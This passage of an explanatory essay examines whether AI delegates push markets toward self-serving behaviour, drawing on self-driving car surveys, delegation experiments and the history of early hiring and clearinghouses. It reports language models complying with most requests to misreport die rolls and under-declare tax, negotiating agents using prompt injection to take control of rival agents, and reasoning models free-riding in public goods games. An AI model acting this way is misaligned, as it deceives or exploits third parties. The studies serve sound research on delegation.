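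In *Moral Decision Making* (2021), Martin, Kusev and colleagues argue that their version is the fairer test. Huang and colleagues told participants to answer from pure self-interest, and the utilitarian law was also safer for them. In the 2021 version the odds are even, so both programs carry the same personal risk and nobody can choose the utilitarian car for selfish reasons.

But even odds also remove the temptation that the unraveling argument relies on. A real buyer knows they will be inside their own car and will almost never meet it on foot. Their risk as a pedestrian comes from other people's cars, so their own purchase does not change it. Both sets of experiments are therefore better evidence of which rule people might support for everyone than of which car they would pick if free to choose. Even that support may depend on how the choice is presented. *Moral reasoning behind the veil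 of ignorance* (Bruno et al., 2023) found that the order in which people received information seemed to matter, and that people made fewer utilitarian choices when they were personally involved.

### Should owners choose the setting?

The legal scholars Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" that would let passengers set how their car weighs their own lives against other people's. Gogoll and Müller argued for one mandatory setting instead. Martin and colleagues summarise the game-theoretic objection to free choice, which is that people would put their own safety first and drivers would end up more likely to die in an accident. This is the unraveling argument applied to cars, and it holds if owners are exposed enough to each other's cars, as in the example above.

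A knob with intermediate settings might not end up at the selfish extreme. Suppose that out of 100 dilemmas, each with one passenger, 60 involve two pedestrians, 30 involve three and 10 involve ten.

| The car puts its passenger first against | Passengers killed | Pedestrians killed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 |
| Up to two pedestrians | 40 | 120 |
| Up to three pedestrians | 10 | 210 |
| Any number | 0 | 310 |

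The first turn of the knob saves 60 passengers and kills two pedestrians for each one saved. The last turn saves only 10 passengers and kills ten pedestrians for each. An owner who cares only about their own safety will turn the knob all the way. An owner who gives a stranger's life a fifth of the weight of their own will stop at three pedestrians per passenger saved, because ten strangers' lives would outweigh their own. If most owners were like this, their cars would still do great harm, but 100 fewer pedestrians would die than if nobody cared about strangers.

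Letting owners choose their car's setting could also make them answerable for that choice. Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a buyer who knowingly picks one program is to blame for the harm it does. If courts held such buyers liable, owners would pay for part of the harm through damages or higher insurance premiums, which would make the selfish setting less attractive.

A mandatory setting could backfire by putting people off self-driving cars. Suppose a million self-protective cars would prevent 40 deaths a year compared with human drivers, and a utilitarian rule would raise this to 49. If the rule deterred more than 9 in 49 buyers, or about 18 percent, it would increase total deaths. Responses to the sixth survey suggest that the rule could deter many buyers, but Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the survey was done at the very start of the public debate and that attitudes may change.

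### What makers and regulators have said

Manufacturers have a commercial reason to favour passengers, who are their customers. In a 2016 interview, the Mercedes-Benz executive Christoph von Hugo assured buyers that the company's future self-driving cars would prioritise the people inside. This fits what one would expect from a provider under the unraveling argument, though an interview is weak evidence of how engineers will program a car.

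Germany issued official guidance on whom a self-driving car should protect, a question many other governments had avoided as of 2021. Mayer and colleagues report that its ethics commission neither required nor prohibited sacrificing a few people to protect many. But it said that a car must not sacrifice people who do not create the traffic risk, such as pedestrians, to save those who do, such as its passengers. A car that always put its passengers first would break this rule, at least if it swerved into a pedestrian to save them. The German participants were less strict than the commission. When the car carried several passengers, even many participants in the pedestrian's role would have let the pedestrian die.

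In 2021, Martin and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that manufacturers would give owners a setting of their own. Without one, a buyer who wanted a self-protective car could only choose between manufacturers. The buyer would have to take the manufacturer's word for how the car would behave, because years of ordinary driving might never reveal it.

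## Experiments with people who act through AI delegates

The car surveys asked people to imagine a purchase. In the experiments below, participants set up or chose delegates that played games or bargained for them, usually with real money at stake. Some test whether people choose more selfish behavior when a machine acts for them. Others test whether selfish instructions earn the principal more. The unraveling argument depends on both, because even a principal willing to use a selfish delegate has no reason to switch to one unless it earns more.

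### Cheating by rule, by example and by goal

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which people privately see a die roll and then report it. Participants reported ten rolls and earned the reported number in cents for each. An honest participant would earn 35 cents on average, and one who always reported a 6 would earn 60.

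In the first study, 597 people either reported the die rolls themselves or had a machine do it. Some of those who used the machine wrote a rule for each of the six possible rolls. Others picked one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from. The rest turned a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 people chose whether to use the machine, and about half did. They behaved much like the people who used the machine in the first study.

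| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote rules for the machine | About 75% |
| Chose examples for the machine | About 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they dislike seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can get the money without explicitly telling the AI to lie, while someone who writes rules has to state which rolls to misreport. Yet honesty fell even among the rule writers, which the researchers had not expected.

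In a further study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and about 25 percent of the instructions asked for some cheating. That is close to the figure for written rules and far below the figure for the dial. A provider could therefore make delegates more self-serving by replacing a text box with a dial. The participants also wrote instructions for human agents, and they asked for no more cheating from machines than from people.

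### Agents that do as they are told

The larger difference was in how the agents responded. When a principal asked for full cheating, human agents often reported honestly, even though they would have earned more by complying. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 percent of such requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79 percent.

Köbis and colleagues repeated the comparison with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35 percent of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Principals wanted machines to declare 82.9 percent of the income and human agents to declare 85.0 percent, a small but statistically significant difference. Across the two tasks, human agents complied with roughly 25 to 40 percent of requests for full cheating. The models complied with about 60 percent in the tax task and 95 percent in the die-roll task.

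The researchers then tried giving the models three different warnings: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting. They placed each warning either in the system instructions, which a developer normally writes, or at the end of the principal's message. The ban at the end of the principal's message worked best, but it usually did not stop all the cheating. GPT-4 was easier to restrain than the three newer models.

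Köbis and colleagues find this discouraging, because a provider would have to write a separate ban for every kind of task. A general instruction to be considerate might do little to stop an assistant from booking every table in town. But all four models are now old, and current ones may respond differently.

Another of their experiments is closer to a market for delegates. Principals saw how several agents had reported past die rolls and then chose one to act for them. They preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. This supports the claim that principals who can see the results will pick self-serving delegates. But the extra money from cheating came from the researchers, so no principal lost anything when another principal's agent lied. The experiment therefore cannot show that everyone ends up worse off.

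### More cooperation through a machine

Other researchers have found the opposite effect. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) report in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* that people cooperated more when programming self-driving vehicles than when driving themselves. The experiments put 1,225 volunteers in a computerised social dilemma, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). Gratch said in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* that he and his colleagues had expected AI representatives to make people more selfish. They attribute the result to the immediate reward for selfishness being less prominent when people program a machine in advance.

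*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) studied groups of six. Each member started with 40 units of money and gave 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group gave at least 120 in total, everyone kept what they had left. If it gave less, everyone had a 90 percent chance of losing the rest.

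| Who made the contributions | Number of groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 66.7% |
| Agents that participants picked from a set of five | 15 | 86.7% |
| Agents that participants set up themselves | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 68.8% |

The five ready-made agents were named only with letters, so a flattering label could not influence the choice. A model based on how people had played the game directly underestimated how many participants would pick an agent that always gave the maximum or one that gave when others did, and overestimated how many would pick the agent that never gave anything.

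There were few groups, though. If two more of the 12 human groups had succeeded, their success rate would have been 83 percent and the difference would have almost disappeared. A self-serving agent was also not the dominant choice, because generosity could be in a participant's own interest. Someone who contributed an equal share of the target kept 20 units, while even a participant who gave nothing could expect to keep only 4 if the group failed.

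*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, reported mixed results. In it, 460 people played in groups of four, with a target of 80 units and a 50 percent risk of loss if they missed it. At that risk, players do equally well on average if everyone contributes an equal share and keeps 20, or if everyone gives nothing and has an even chance of keeping 40. When each contribution had to be 0, 2 or 4, groups that programmed delegates gave about 92 units on average, which was more than groups that played directly and well over the target.

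When participants could also choose 1 or 3, delegation made no significant difference to the total. Groups with delegates reached the target less often than groups that played directly, 91 percent of which succeeded. People could not change a delegate's program during the game, so they could not correct mistakes. They could revise it before an unannounced second game, but they did not use the revision to give up on cooperation. In the version with three choices, the average total for groups with delegates settled at almost exactly 80.

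Delegates also made the members' final earnings less equal in both experiments. Some principals paid for the group's success while others benefited from it. The generous ones therefore have reason to reconsider their choice of delegate if the game continues long enough.

### Why the results differ

Planning ahead may explain part of the difference, because a person who instructs a delegate beforehand cannot react angrily when someone else holds back. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe another experiment by de Melo in which people acted more fairly through a machine. They acted just as fairly when they had to state in advance what they would do in every situation, with no mention of programming an agent. The fairness may therefore have come from deciding early rather than from using a machine.

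But the rule writers in the die-roll task also decided in advance, and they cheated more than people who reported for themselves. Deciding in advance probably helps most when people would otherwise react to each other, and the die-roll task had no other players to fear or punish.

The harm also fell on different people. In the collective-risk game, participants who undermined the group put their own money at risk. In the die-roll task the researchers bore the cost, and in the tax task the Red Cross did. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite several studies of negotiation and trading in which people designed agents that were more selfish than people usually are in person. They add that Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber found that principals choosing human agents tended to pick whoever would give away the least.

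The interface differed too. Participants in the collective-risk game had to decide how much their agent would give, much as the rule writers had to decide what the machine would report, and neither group had a dial marked "profit". None of these experiments varied timing, harm and interface separately, so the contribution of each is uncertain. But a user who tells an assistant to get the best price from a stranger gives a vague goal and bears almost none of the harm, so ordinary bargaining looks more like the die-roll task than like a group effort to reach a shared target.

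### Haggling among colleagues

Even if people are willing to give selfish instructions, the instructions may not earn them anything. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this in a market for employees' belongings. Claude interviewed 69 volunteers from the company's San Francisco office about what they wanted to buy and sell and how their agents should negotiate. Each volunteer had a budget of $100. Without consulting anyone, the agents then listed items, haggled and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees met afterwards to exchange the goods.

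Some participants asked for a friendly negotiator, while others wanted one that would bargain hard. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions sold their items for about $6 more, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. Adjusting for asking prices shrank the difference to about $1, which was not statistically significant. Aggressive instructions did not significantly change the chance of selling an item or the price buyers paid.

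The adjustment may hide part of the effect, because asking for a high price is one way to bargain hard. But the aggressive sellers may instead have owned better things. The estimates were also imprecise. Buyers with aggressive instructions paid 56 cents more on average, but the reported p-value implies a margin of error of nearly $4 either way, so the data are also consistent with a saving of $3 an item. The experiment found no evidence that aggressive instructions help, but it does not rule out a useful gain.

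The choice of model had a clearer effect. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and in two of the runs it randomly gave some participants a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, which are substantial differences given the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

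By these estimates, the price would rise by only 23 cents if both sides upgraded from Haiku to Opus. The price advantage therefore comes mostly from having a better model than the other side. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. That could be a gain for the whole market, unless those deals would otherwise have gone to Haiku users.

Participants hardly noticed which model they had. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Such weak feedback would slow any switch to better delegates.

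The participants were volunteers who worked together at the company that makes the agents, and they would meet face to face to hand over the goods. One asked for a gentle approach because he did not want his coworkers to see him as a haggler. Strangers might give harsher instructions, and their counterparts might be less forgiving. Anthropic acknowledges that the market was not especially competitive. It also notes that its result somewhat conflicts with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which how people prompted their agents did affect performance.

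### Warm and dominant negotiators

A much larger competition found that instructions matter. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their instructions. The agents negotiated with each other about 120,000 times, over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer.

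The researchers scored the instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and understanding of the other side's needs, and for dominance. Warm agents reached deals more often. In the lease and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade concessions on different issues, they also earned more points overall. But when negotiations ended in a deal, warm agents gained less from it and dominant agents gained more.

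Whether a warm or a cold agent earns more depends on how many deals the cold one loses by being cold. Suppose, with invented figures, that a warm agent closes 90 percent of its negotiations at 50 points each and a cold one closes 70 percent at 60 points. The warm agent averages 45 points per negotiation and the cold one 42. If the cold agent closed 80 percent, it would average 48 and earn more. A principal with no alternative buyer should therefore worry more about losing the deal than one with ten other buyers.

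The results are averages over whichever agents people happened to enter. They do not show how an agent would do against opponents that were nearly all warm or nearly all cold, so they cannot be used to identify the type of game. The prizes also rewarded joint gains and the impression left on the other side, which gave contestants reasons to write warm instructions, and a real principal might not have those reasons.

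Warmth also differs from cooperation, since a friendly agent can still lie about a rival offer. Vaccaro and colleagues found that prompt injection, where one agent's message contains text meant to take control of the other agent, could be useful in these negotiations. A delegate that did this politely would count as warm even though it was self-serving.

Human counterparts may be harder to exploit. People tend to cooperate less with machines than with each other. According to *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, agents that acted fairly overcame this reluctance, while selfish and altruistic ones did not. A principal whose delegate deals with people might therefore do best with a fair one.

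### Good bargainers that people did not want

A delegate can also help its principal without taking anything from others. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), Zhu, Thain and colleagues had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each person valued the colours differently, so a trade could benefit both sides. Participants played one game with an adviser that suggested moves, one with a coach that commented on their plans, and one with a delegate that could act for them. All three assistants used the same model, and participants decided each turn whether to use the one available.

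Earlier groups without AI captured 54 percent of the possible gains, and groups with access to the delegate captured about 8 percentage points more. The difference was not statistically significant after a correction for testing several kinds of help at once. Groups with the adviser or the coach did about as well as groups without AI.

In the delegate games, participants who never let the delegate make an offer earned 22 percent more than people in the earlier groups. Zhu and colleagues see this as a sign that delegates improved the offers available to everyone. But this difference was not significant after correction either, and better bargainers may have been more likely to play for themselves, so the result is at most a hint that capable delegates can help people who do not use them. It also depends on a game in which most of the benefit comes from finding good trades. When two people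 haggle over the price of one chair, a better bargainer mostly takes money from the other side.

When asked which kind of help they would choose next time, 44 percent of participants picked the adviser and 19 percent picked the delegate. Many said they wanted to stay in control. Most participants in the die-roll, tax and collective-risk experiments also said they would rather do the task themselves in future. This reluctance to delegate could slow the spread of both self-serving and cooperative delegates. It may be weaker for tedious work, such as sending hundreds of job applications, than for a short, paid game.

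### Buying capability and getting free-riding

A principal might also end up with a less cooperative delegate without asking for one. Many recent models work through a problem in steps before they answer, and principals may choose them because they are better at difficult tasks. Some evidence suggests that these reasoning models are also more likely to free-ride.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) compared models in a repeated public goods game. Reasoning models contributed less than ordinary language models and free-rode much more often, which ordinary models almost never did. Llama 3.3, an ordinary model, contributed an average of about 18.7 of its 20 tokens, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed about 5.4. Before each round, the agents could also join a group whose members could reward and punish each other. The reasoning models were less willing to join, even though these rewards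 and punishments could have made cooperation worthwhile.

Different companies trained these models on different data, so the models differ in more than whether they reason. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) gives more direct evidence because it tested the same model, GPT-4o, with and without step-by-step reasoning. In a public goods game played once in groups of four, the model cooperated much less often when instructed to reason step by step, and less still as the number of steps increased. It also cooperated less after reflecting on its first decision.

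In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, groups of cooperative models earned more than less cooperative groups. But in a mixed group, a principal who switched to a reasoning model because it was better at other tasks would also gain from its free riding, at the others' expense. Unraveling could then begin even if nobody chose a delegate because it was selfish.

The models in both papers are several generations old, and the games left out the contracts and reputations that real principals might use. In CoopEval, even openly selfish newer models mostly cooperated with binding contracts, so the free-riding in the two papers' games may not carry over to markets with such contracts.

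## Early hiring in matching markets and the clearinghouse remedy

Early hiring is the best-documented form of unraveling in real markets. Binding contracts can protect cooperation, but in some job markets they have undermined it, because an employer can use one to secure a candidate before its rivals are ready to choose. If the rivals respond by hiring even earlier, employers can end up choosing people long before anyone knows who is good. Roth and Xing found professions in which employers and candidates signed contracts up to two years before the job began.

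### Why an employer hires early

Suppose employers A and B each have one job to fill, and three students will graduate next year. One will be worth 10 to her employer, one 4 and one 1, but nobody yet knows which is which. All three would rather work for A. If both employers wait until graduation, A hires the best student and gets 10, and B hires the next best and gets 4.

If B instead hires one of the three at random now, its hire will be worth (10 + 4 + 1)/3 = 5 on average. A then waits and takes the better of the other two, who will be worth 10 two times in three and 4 otherwise, or 8 on average. B gains 1 and A loses 2. The total falls from 14 to 13 because one time in three B hires the weakest student and a better one is left without a job.

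B also needs a student who will accept. A student who values a job at A at 10, a job at B at 6 and no job at 0 will accept B's offer, because waiting gives her an equal chance of each outcome, worth 5.3 on average. If she refused and B hired someone else, she would have an even chance of getting A's job, worth only 5 on average.

A would expect only 5 if it also hired at random, so it waits, and the unraveling is partial. Unraveling goes further in an example by Roth and Xing, because employers already have some idea who is good. Three firms value the best candidate at 4, the second at 2 and the third at 1, and the early front-runner has a two-thirds chance of proving the best. The second most popular firm gets 2 if everyone waits but can expect 3.2 if it hires the front-runner early. If it plans to do that, the most popular firm can expect at most 2.7 by waiting, but 3.2 by making the front-runner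 an early offer itself. It is then an equilibrium for every firm to hire early.

Early hiring can leave everyone worse off if candidates don't yet know what work will suit them. In another of Roth and Xing's examples, it cuts the three firms' expected payoffs from 10, 7 and 7 to 7.4, 6.6 and 6.6, and all three students also do worse.

Early hiring is less attractive when a bad hire does more harm. If the weakest student were worth −5 to her employer instead of 1, B could expect only 3 from hiring at random, so it would wait and get 4. Roth and Xing suggest this may be why economics departments don't hire professors years in advance. It is hard to judge a student's research before much of the dissertation exists.

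Higher pay doesn't necessarily stop hiring from moving earlier. Large US law firms competed fiercely on salaries in the 1980s, but by the middle of the decade some students had offers of summer jobs, the usual route to a permanent post, before starting law school. The risks became clear in 1991, when some firms withdrew offers that students had accepted more than a year earlier. Roth's *Marketplace Institutions Related to the Timing of Transactions* (2010) again used large law firms as an example of unraveling in a market with competitive prices. These accounts are too old to show how law firms hire in 2026.

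### Agreeing on a date

The obvious remedy is for employers to agree not to hire before a certain date. US federal judges have tried this repeatedly with their law clerks, who are often among the most promising new graduates. In the 1950s, judges chose clerks at the end of the third and final year of law school. By about 1990, many were choosing them in the middle of the second year.

For 1990, judges in most federal appeals courts agreed to make no clerkship offers before noon on May 1. A few called students early, and the students then phoned other judges they preferred. In the District of Columbia, hiring was almost over by 12:15. Of 65 appeals judges who answered a survey, 52 said someone they had wanted to interview had a clerkship before the deadline. The federal judiciary's governing body dropped a later set of dates in 1998 after widespread violations, as Kagel and Roth note in *The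 Dynamics of Reorganization in Matching Markets* (2000).

Some judges did not want a common date. Alex Kozinski, an appeals judge in the western United States, argued that early offers were an important bargaining tool for judges with less prestige or less attractive locations. Like employer B, he had good reason to prefer the unraveled market.

Judges tried again after an earlier plan broke down, with Above the Law calling it "pretty much dead". The *Federal Law Clerk Hiring Plan, 3rd and 4th Pilot Years* (2020), published on OSCAR, the courts' online application system, sets out the newer plan. It began with students who entered law school in 2017, and it delays applications until after their second year. In 2026, applications opened at noon on June 8. But only some judges follow the plan, mostly liberals or Democratic appointees, according to David Lat, who writes the legal newsletter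 Original Jurisdiction. He also reports complaints of a "mad scramble", because judges could start interviewing a day after applications opened. The 2022 version of the plan (OSCAR, 2022) let judges hire people who had already graduated at any time.

A common date can fail even when everyone respects it, because employers may not have time to make all their offers. If an employer's first choice takes a day to refuse, its second choice may have accepted another job. Economists call this congestion. US hospitals, which had been hiring medical students two years before graduation, agreed on a common date in 1945 and at first gave students ten days to reply. By 1949, they considered 12 hours too long. Employers in many markets also make "exploding" offers, which a candidate must accept or refuse almost immediately.

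### What a clearinghouse does

In 1952, the hospitals and students adopted a central clearinghouse. Employers and candidates still arrange their own interviews, but then each sends the clearinghouse a ranked list instead of making or accepting offers. Niederle and Roth (2007), in *The Effects of a Centralized Clearinghouse on Job Placement*, describe the usual procedure, called deferred acceptance. A computer runs it on everyone's behalf:

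1. Each candidate applies to the employer at the top of their list.
2. Each employer holds the best applications it has received, up to the number of jobs it has, and rejects the rest.
3. Each rejected candidate applies to the next employer on their list. Employers compare the new applications with those they are holding and again keep only the best.
4. When there are no more rejections, or the rejected candidates have run out of employers, the applications on hold become jobs.

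With employers A and B, all three students first apply to A, which holds the best and rejects the other two. Those two then apply to B, which holds the better one. The result is the same as if both employers had waited and chosen in turn. Congestion is no longer a problem, since the computer can handle thousands of rejections at once. In simple cases, candidates have no reason to misstate their preferences, because applying first to an employer that rejects them doesn't hurt their chances with the next.

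The resulting match is stable, meaning that no employer and candidate would both prefer each other to the partners they got. For example, B would prefer the best student, but she prefers A.

British medicine shows why stability matters. In the late 1960s, hospitals were hiring students a year and a half before graduation, and several regions set up clearinghouses with different rules. Newcastle's clearinghouse multiplied the rank a hospital gave a student by the rank the student gave the hospital, and filled jobs in order from the lowest product.

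Suppose a hospital ranks Ann second and Ben third, while Ann ranks the hospital second and Ben ranks it first. The product of the two ranks is 3 for Ben and 4 for Ann, so Ben gets the job if the hospital's first choice goes elsewhere. If Ann's first choice also hires someone else, she may end up somewhere she likes less than this hospital, even though the hospital would have preferred her to Ben. Deferred acceptance would have let the hospital hold Ben's application and then drop it when Ann's arrived.

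Under the Newcastle rule, Ann and the hospital can protect themselves by agreeing beforehand to rank each other first. By the time the region gave up its scheme in 1981, 80 percent of the lists contained only one choice, which the hospital and student had arranged in advance. Similar schemes failed in Birmingham and Sheffield, while stable ones in Edinburgh and Cardiff largely stopped early hiring. Two unstable schemes survived, at Cambridge and the London Hospital. Both markets were small, and the participants had continuing relationships with each other.

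### Testing the two rules

The British regions differed in other ways too, so Kagel and Roth compared the two rules in a laboratory. In each session, six participants played employers and six played workers. Half on each side were worth about $15 to a partner, and the rest about $5. Each market had three periods, and a match cost each partner $2 in the first period, $1 in the second and nothing in the third. Employers could make only one offer per period, so anyone who waited until the third might end up unmatched.

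After ten such markets, a clearinghouse replaced the third period for the next 15 markets. Three sessions used deferred acceptance and three used the Newcastle rule, all with identical instructions. Just before the change, early matches cost participants an average of $7.74 per market. In the last five markets, they cost $1.74 under deferred acceptance and $6.14 under the Newcastle rule.

The experimenters had expected most participants to be eager to try the clearinghouse, but many kept trying to match early. Those who failed to match early ended up in the clearinghouse by accident, and they generally did well when it used deferred acceptance. The most valuable workers then began refusing early offers while employers were still making them.

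Each rule was tested in only three sessions, though the difference was statistically significant. The difference also depended on the stakes. In other sessions, a match between two of the most valuable participants paid $5 less, so ending up with the wrong partner cost less. Under both rules, early matching there fell as soon as the clearinghouse opened and showed no significant trend after that.

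### A match that collapsed and came back

A stable clearinghouse doesn't remove every reason to hire early. If employers A and B join one, B still gets 4 by waiting for the match and 5 by hiring at random before it. Roth and Xing prove that unraveling can occur even when the later match would be stable. Toronto law firms adopted a stable clearinghouse for trainees in 1986, but many students soon felt they had to get a summer job with a firm well before the match.

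Starting in 1986, a clearinghouse in the United States matched doctors with fellowships, or training posts, in gastroenterology, the branch of medicine that treats the digestive system. Niederle and Roth, in *The Gastroenterology Fellowship Market* (2005), trace its collapse to 1996, when hospitals cut posts as planned but the number of applicants unexpectedly fell even further, leaving 0.9 applicants per post, down from at least 1.3. Hospitals noticed the shortage of applicants first and made early offers, which applicants accepted because they still thought posts were scarce.

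The clearinghouse had about 300 posts in 1996, 213 in 1997, 99 in 1998 and only 14 in 1999. Each hospital that left gave the others less reason to stay. The clearinghouse did not recover, even though the number of applicants soon did. Afterward, interviews moved earlier and more doctors stayed at the hospital where they had trained, but pay did not seem to change.

By 2005, many hospitals wanted the clearinghouse back but feared that competitors would hire before it opened. The profession therefore adopted the *Resolution Regarding Gastroenterology Fellowship Applicants*, which let a doctor who had accepted an early offer resign the post and enter the match. Its stated aim was to make it "unprofitable" for hospitals to press applicants to accept early.

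The same rule would change B's decision. Suppose B hires a student at random, and she learns how good she is before the match. If she is the best of the three, she resigns and goes to A, and B gets the student worth 4. If she is worth 4 or 1, she stays, because A will not take her. On average B gets (4 + 4 + 1)/3 = 3, which is less than it would get by waiting.

| | A expects | B expects | Total |
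|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait for the match | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| B hires early, acceptance binding | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| B hires early, student may withdraw | 10 | 3 | 13 |

US graduate schools already had a similar rule, under which a student's acceptance is not binding before April 15. An experiment in *Market Culture* found wasteful early hiring when employers could make exploding offers and acceptances were binding, which also supports the reasoning.

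The gastroenterology match returned in 2006. After its second year, *The Gastroenterology Fellowship Match* (Niederle, Proctor and Roth, 2008) surveyed the directors of 155 training programmes. Of the 68 whose answers were analysed, 61 had taken part in the match. Half of the programmes did not begin interviewing until February, compared with October before the match returned, and only five of 58 participating programmes said they had made early offers. Programmes that ignored the rules may have been less likely to reply, but the match has lasted, and it filled 755 of 759 posts in 2026 (Becker's ASC, *2026 gastroenterology fellowship match*). The withdrawal rule probably helped, but the profession introduced it together with the new match, so nobody can separate their effects.

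### From jobs to delegates

These markets show that participants can jointly restore an arrangement that none of them could restore alone. If the choice of AI delegates is an assurance game, agreeing on a common date for switching to cooperative delegates might be enough. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, each principal would still gain by switching back, as B gained by hiring early, so the principals would also need a rule that removed this gain.

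Early hiring, however, does a different kind of harm from a self-serving delegate. It is wasteful because people commit before they have the information to choose well. The student who accepts B's offer isn't exploited, since she expects to do better by accepting. A self-serving delegate usually harms people who never agreed to it, and waiting for more information would not help them. Stability doesn't protect them either, because an arrangement between two sellers' delegates could be stable and still overcharge every customer.

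AI delegates could also make early contracting more or less common. They can process offers in seconds, which should reduce congestion. But B's gain in the example doesn't come from congestion, so faster delegates would not remove that gain.

The right to withdraw may be the most useful idea to borrow. A delegate that pressures a seller into accepting a low price within a minute gains little if the seller can cancel the next day and take a better offer. But free cancellation also lets an assistant book a table at every restaurant in town. The hiring markets faced a similar problem. The gastroenterology rule requires doctors to give up an early post before they submit their list, and US law schools' recruitment standards in 1988 limited students to four open offers at a time. A booking site could likewise let each user hold only one table per evening.

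No organisation appears to run a clearinghouse through which principals choose their delegates. Such a clearinghouse could collect promises to use cooperative delegates and put them into effect only once enough principals had signed up. Enforcing those promises would be harder than in medicine. When a hospital fills a post early, it has one fewer to offer in the match, and others can eventually notice. If a principal rewrites its delegate's instructions, the change may stay hidden.
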